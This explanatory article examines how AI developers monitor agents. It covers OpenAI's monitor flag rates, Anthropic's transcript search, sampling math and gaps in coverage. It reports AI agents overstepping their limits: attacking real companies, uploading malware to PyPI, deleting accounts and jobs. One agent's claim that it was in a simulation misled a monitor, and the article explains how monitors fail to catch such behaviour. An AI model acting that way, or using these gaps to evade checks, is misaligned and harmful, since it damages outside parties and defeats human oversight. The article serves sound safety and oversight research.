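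This delay matters most for fast attacks. Planted instructions typically leave a two-message window, so a monitor that lags behind the agent by even a few messages will usually be too late. It has more time when harm builds up over many requests. A run-level monitor therefore works best alongside a check that can block single actions, and OpenAI advises developers to keep their own safeguards.

A monitor also has to run wherever agents work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards already in its products would have prevented this, which suggests they were not in place during the cybersecurity test. OpenAI's internal monitoring now covers all of Astra's tool use, including during training and evaluations, and can page staff who can stop a run.

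The system card gives no false-alarm rate for the service customers use, but one of its experiments provides a rough ceiling. In a simulation, Astra produced a new final turn for 54,218 past Codex tasks, and OpenAI's monitor graded each turn for severity from 0 to 4. Only 34 turns, or 0.063%, reached level 3 or above, so the false-alarm rate at that level was at most 0.063% per turn, even if every flag was wrong. If errors were independent, a run with 100 turns would have up to a 6% chance of a false alarm. The service customers use may have a different threshold.

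GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 such flags on the same tasks. Astra probably behaves better, since it also did better in tests that did not depend on this monitor. But the monitor judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found elsewhere that Astra's reasoning tends to be shorter and to reveal less. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be because the monitor caught a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour.

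Neither model received a level 4 flag, which is for behaviour that seems to be part of a broader misaligned plan. Outside synthetic tests, every level 4 flag OpenAI has recorded was a false positive, so precision at that level is zero so far. Yet these are the most important flags for OpenAI to investigate. It has no real cases to learn from, so it has to check the monitor with synthetic ones, much as airports test their screeners with fake bombs.

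## Anthropic's search for a few incidents in 481 million transcripts

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar during past cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the results of its first search. A longer Anthropic assessment from September describes a much larger search.

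### Three incidents, then a fourth

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic used AI agents to search 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Within a day, Anthropic had found three incidents of unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

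- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as its fictional target. It took user data and, in at least one run, deleted a user's account.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python programs. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Claude used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it realised that the company was real.

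The search missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outside organisation's machine after losing contact with its own target. This run was not among the 141,006, so a better classifier would not have caught it. Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access and noticed them only in August, while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

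Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed these in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or greater severity.

The four incidents comprise seven runs. Treating each run as one transcript gives a rough prevalence for each set.

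| Set searched | Transcripts | Runs with an incident | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Wider search | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| Flagged by the first stage | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |

The first stage flagged 1.9% of the transcripts, and its precision was less than one in a million. That is acceptable for a filter that takes little compute, because it removed 98% of the transcripts and made incidents about 52 times as common in the rest. But the second stage then needed a very low false-alarm rate. If Claude had wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 1,000, people would have had 9,200 to check. Keeping that number below 100 would have required a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 92,000.

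The table also shows that the results depend heavily on which transcripts a developer searches. The wider search covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts as the first but found only one more run, from the same type of test as the others.

### How much a clean search proves

The wider search is good evidence that Anthropic's logs don't contain many more incidents like these four, but weaker evidence that they contain none. A search that finds only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four were also an easy test, because Anthropic already knew about them and they all happened in exercises built by the same partner.

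A search for web addresses can also miss harm that doesn't involve the internet, such as an agent sabotaging code on an internal network, and milder incidents may remain undetected. In a separate check of recent internal tests, Anthropic found that models had made use of several misconfigured sandboxes, though without compromising any outside system.

Without the search, the incidents might have stayed hidden. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. PyPI's security system removed the malicious package within an hour, but that did not alert Anthropic. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, so they went undiscovered for up to three months. A record of outside complaints, which works fairly well for card fraud, would have missed at least two of the incidents.

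In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice a misbehaving model through routine monitoring, since it found these incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Anthropic acknowledges that it had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

### Which monitors would have caught them

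Anthropic replayed the three main incidents through several monitors. The blocking classifier caught them reliably, but Anthropic had built it for that purpose after the incidents, so its results are less informative than those of the older monitors.

The classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for cyberattacks would have blocked all three runs, but they cannot tell a permitted exercise from a real attack. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. When they scored only Claude's actions, they still flagged more than 40% of turns in each run, including many before Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic does not use these classifiers in cybersecurity tests because they would flag too much.

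The next table compares auto mode with the offline monitor that Anthropic uses on its own staff's agents. Anthropic also tested the offline monitor with access to only the user's messages, the agent's actions and their results.

| Incident | Actions auto mode would block | Offline monitor, with the agent's reasoning | Offline monitor, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flags about 1% of actions, likely misses the incident | Flags about 50% of actions |
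| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flags about 50% of actions during the attack | No result given |
| Research model | 7% | Catches the incident | Flags nothing |

The offline monitor missed the most serious incident because the agent, Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and the monitor took this as evidence that nobody could be harmed. Auto mode's classifier does not read the agent's reasoning, which may be why it did much better on this run.

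Hiding the reasoning can also make the monitor miss incidents. The research model's actions looked much like an ordinary exercise, and the offline monitor caught that incident only because the model's reasoning described the harm. A developer could run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and flag a run if either version does. The two versions made different mistakes on these incidents, so using both would be more useful than running the same one twice. The second check would also add false alarms, and three incidents are too few to estimate how many.

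Anthropic's investigators initially made the same mistake as the monitor. In July they reported, largely because Claude had said so, that it had believed it was in a simulation. In September they wrote that they should not have made such strong claims on that basis. They had since shown each tool result from the run in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly treated a result as real in only about 1% of its actions. The evidence was therefore recognisable, but the agent's own account of events made it harder to recognise.

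Even a slow monitor could have prevented much of the harm. Each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 had decided to upload the package by its 69th action but did not manage to publish it until about its 1,400th, leaving more than 1,300 actions during which somebody could have stopped it.

### A queue of 50 runs a week

Anthropic described its routine offline monitoring in an August 2026 risk report. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists how much of each type of internal traffic the monitors read.

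| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

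A second stage removes likely false alarms and passes about 50 runs a week to researchers, who read them.

This queue limits the false-alarm rate. Let $N$ be the number of runs in a week, $c$ the share that the monitor reads, and $k$ the number that people can review. Since nearly all runs are harmless, the false-alarm rate of the whole pipeline can be at most about

$$f \le \frac{k}{cN}.$$

For a developer that monitors a million runs a week, a queue of 50 allows a false-alarm rate of 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. If the first stage flags 1% of harmless runs, the second stage has to discard 99.5% of those flags.

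The filter makes the reviewers' job much easier. Suppose ten of the million runs are dangerous and six of them get through both stages. Then six of the 50 runs in the queue are dangerous, or 12%, compared with one in 1,100 when people read every flag from the invented classifier at the start. That should weaken the low-prevalence effect. But nobody reads the other four dangerous runs, and a developer that looks only at its queue can't know they exist.

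The formula also shows why monitoring more traffic is expensive. If a monitor checks 0.2% of runs and sends 50 a week to human reviewers, it would send them 25,000 a week if it checked every run. The developer would then need 500 times as many reviewers or a false-alarm rate 500 times lower.

### Coverage limits detection

A dangerous run reaches somebody who acts on it only if the monitor reads it, the monitor flags it and the reviewer recognises the danger. If $s$ is the sensitivity of the monitoring pipeline and $r$ the sensitivity of the reviewers, the chance of detection is

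$$D = c \times s \times r.$$

If monitoring covers 25% of runs, the pipeline flags 80% of the dangerous runs among them, and reviewers recognise 80% of those flagged, the developer detects 16% of all dangerous runs. With 0.2% coverage, it detects at most one dangerous run in 500, however good the monitor and reviewers are. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in the traffic it sampled at a rate of 0.2%.

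The limit of one in 500 applies when the developer samples whole runs, or when the harm lies in a single request. Anthropic's rates appear to apply to individual requests to the model, and a long run contains many. If each request has an independent 0.2% chance of selection, the monitor has a 98% chance of reading at least one of Mythos 5's 1,881 actions. The chance that it flags at least one is only about 4% at the 1% flag rate from the replay, and about 85% at the 50% rate without the agent's reasoning.

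Sampling is therefore much better at catching prolonged or repeated misbehaviour than a single harmful act. If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of detection, the developer's chance of catching at least one reaches 50% after about 350 attempts and 95% after about 1,500.

Anthropic's risk report relies partly on the argument, as thezvi summarises it, that a model would have to think about serious sabotage so often that a monitor would catch it at least once. Thezvi is sceptical because the developer would also have to tell signs of serious sabotage apart from the milder misbehaviour it already sees and tolerates. The argument is reasonable for a model that misbehaves often in many settings, but much weaker for one that acts only when a rare opportunity arises.

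Some AI use can also go entirely unmonitored without anyone realising. In one case from the risk report, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents that ran without permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Neither logging nor monitoring covered the employee's use of AI, so staff learned of the agents only from the missing jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

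Anthropic said in September that it had extended its monitoring to nearly all internal use of agents, so the mid-July sampling rates above are probably out of date.

### Eleven months without flags

A monitor that has stopped working produces no alarms, so it looks the same as a working monitor with nothing to find. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for almost a year nobody noticed the filters were off.

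Anthropic uses classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so nothing from these platforms reached a reviewer.

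Anthropic had kept the transcripts and later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check them. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, about nine per million exchanges. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors hired to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the contractors' tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, but it depends on Sonnet 5's sensitivity, because staff read only 92 transcripts, all of which it had flagged.

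Anthropic could repair the damage only because it had kept the transcripts. If the setting had also stopped it from storing them, as happened with the agent that deleted jobs, it would have had nothing to check.

Seeded tests, like the fake weapons added to airport X-ray images, would have exposed the fault quickly. A developer can send a few known positives a day through every route to its models. If none of them produces a flag, the classifier is off. This is much easier than measuring sensitivity precisely, because a classifier that normally catches 90% of such cases would miss three in a row only one time in 1,000.

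Seeding works only on routes the developer knows to test. Anthropic's previous risk report, in February, had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere. A developer can find forgotten routes by comparing its monitoring logs with an independent record of usage, such as the computing time each group of users consumes.

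### What outsiders need to know

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that companies publish too little for outsiders to judge their monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic both test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged these transcripts, but not how often those flags passed the later filters and reached a person. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged everything employees had independently flagged, which proves little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

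Without the missing figures, a published detection rate can be very misleading. Suppose a company truthfully reports that its monitor flags 90% of synthetic attacks, but the filter keeps half of those and reviewers recognise 80% of what they see. The pipeline then detects 36% of the attacks it reads. If it reads a quarter of all traffic, it detects 9% of all attacks.

GovAI makes five recommendations, most of which correspond to terms in the formula for detection.

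| Companies should report or ensure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of use | Coverage, $c$ |
| The share of synthetic attacks that reach human review | Pipeline sensitivity, $s$ |
| The share of those that reviewers escalate | Reviewer sensitivity, $r$ |
| The time between an attack and its detection | Whether anyone can still prevent harm |
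| That synthetic attacks resemble real ones | Whether the estimates of $s$ and $r$ are valid |

GovAI made these recommendations before Anthropic published its August risk report, which gives coverage by type of traffic and so partly meets the first. Coverage is the easiest of the five to publish, since a company can calculate it from its logs without running any tests.

A developer can easily make enough synthetic attacks to reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but following the fifth recommendation and making them realistic is much harder. An attacker in a synthetic transcript might write openly about its plan, which would make the attack easy to detect. Mythos 5 instead argued in detail that its actions were harmless. A test set without agents that rationalize harmful actions would have led to an overestimate of the monitor's sensitivity to the most serious incident Anthropic found.

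Developers can make tests more realistic by altering transcripts of real incidents. For example, removing the agent's reasoning from the Mythos 5 run showed what had misled the monitor. They could also change the target, the agent's stated excuse or the order of events, and see which changes make the monitor miss the incident. Variants of one incident share many features, though, so they are weaker evidence than separate incidents.

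It also helps to have a skilled tester try to defeat the monitor, because they can look for weaknesses that a fixed set of attacks does not cover. A METR employee spent three weeks doing this with Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Such a test should cover the whole pipeline. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) in April and corrected it three days later to make clear that one such exercise, on its monitoring of training, had tested a key component rather than the full system.

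Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks, to investigate the four incidents. This would let METR independently check more than the published figures. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings, so most of the evidence about the incidents still comes from Anthropic.

### Looking for misses among unflagged runs

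Synthetic attacks test how well a monitor catches dangers that somebody thought of. To estimate how many real dangers the monitor misses, a developer has to examine runs it did not flag. Screening programmes get some of this information from cancers that appear between screenings, but a missed dangerous run may never have an effect that anybody connects with the agent.

The simplest method is to draw unflagged runs at random and have experts read them carefully. Let $q$ be the share of unflagged runs that are dangerous. The chance of finding none in a sample of $n$ is $(1-q)^n$. For a clean sample to rule out a rate of $q$ or more with 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 5%, which requires

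$$n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{q} \approx \frac{3}{q}.$$

| Rate of missed dangerous runs to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

Reading 300,000 runs at ten minutes each would take 25 people a year. The invented company's classifier finds nine dangerous runs a week among a million. Even if the readers found no dangerous runs in their sample, the rate among unflagged runs could still be as high as 1 in 100,000, or about ten misses a week. The classifier's sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 48% to 100%.

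These numbers also assume that the experts recognise every dangerous run. If they recognise only half, the sample has to be twice as large.

Small random samples are just as unhelpful for testing reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of 100 randomly chosen items that include two defects, where a single miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak suggests instead taking equal numbers of routine, borderline and defective items, then reweighting the results to match how common each type is in practice.

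A developer cannot sort unflagged runs by whether they are dangerous, but it can sort them by the monitor's score and read more of those just below the threshold. If band $h$ contains $N_h$ runs, and experts read $n_h$ of them at random and find $x_h$ dangerous, the estimated number of misses is

$$\hat M = \sum_h \frac{N_h\,x_h}{n_h}.$$

If the team in the invented example at the start flags only the 100 highest-scoring runs, the unflagged runs contain an average of seven dangerous ones, including three in the next 900 and three in the 9,000 after that. A random sample of 1,900 unflagged runs would contain an average of 0.01 dangerous ones. Reading all of the next 900 and a random 1,000 of the following 9,000 would find about three for the same effort.

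This method works well for near misses, but not for dangerous runs that the monitor scores as entirely harmless. The remaining 990,000 runs have the lowest scores, and finding no dangerous runs in a sample of 1,000 from that band would still be compatible with almost 3,000 in the whole band. The Mythos 5 run might well have been in such a band, since the offline monitor accepted the agent's explanation for nearly everything it did.

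Only a machine can read enough low-scoring runs to narrow that range. A developer can have a slower, more capable model read several hundred thousand of them and send people only the ones it flags, much as Anthropic had Claude read 9.2 million transcripts. This gives a lower limit on the number of misses, because the second model may miss some of the same runs as the first. If the routine monitor has access to the agent's reasoning, the developer can reduce this overlap by giving the second model only the actions and their results.
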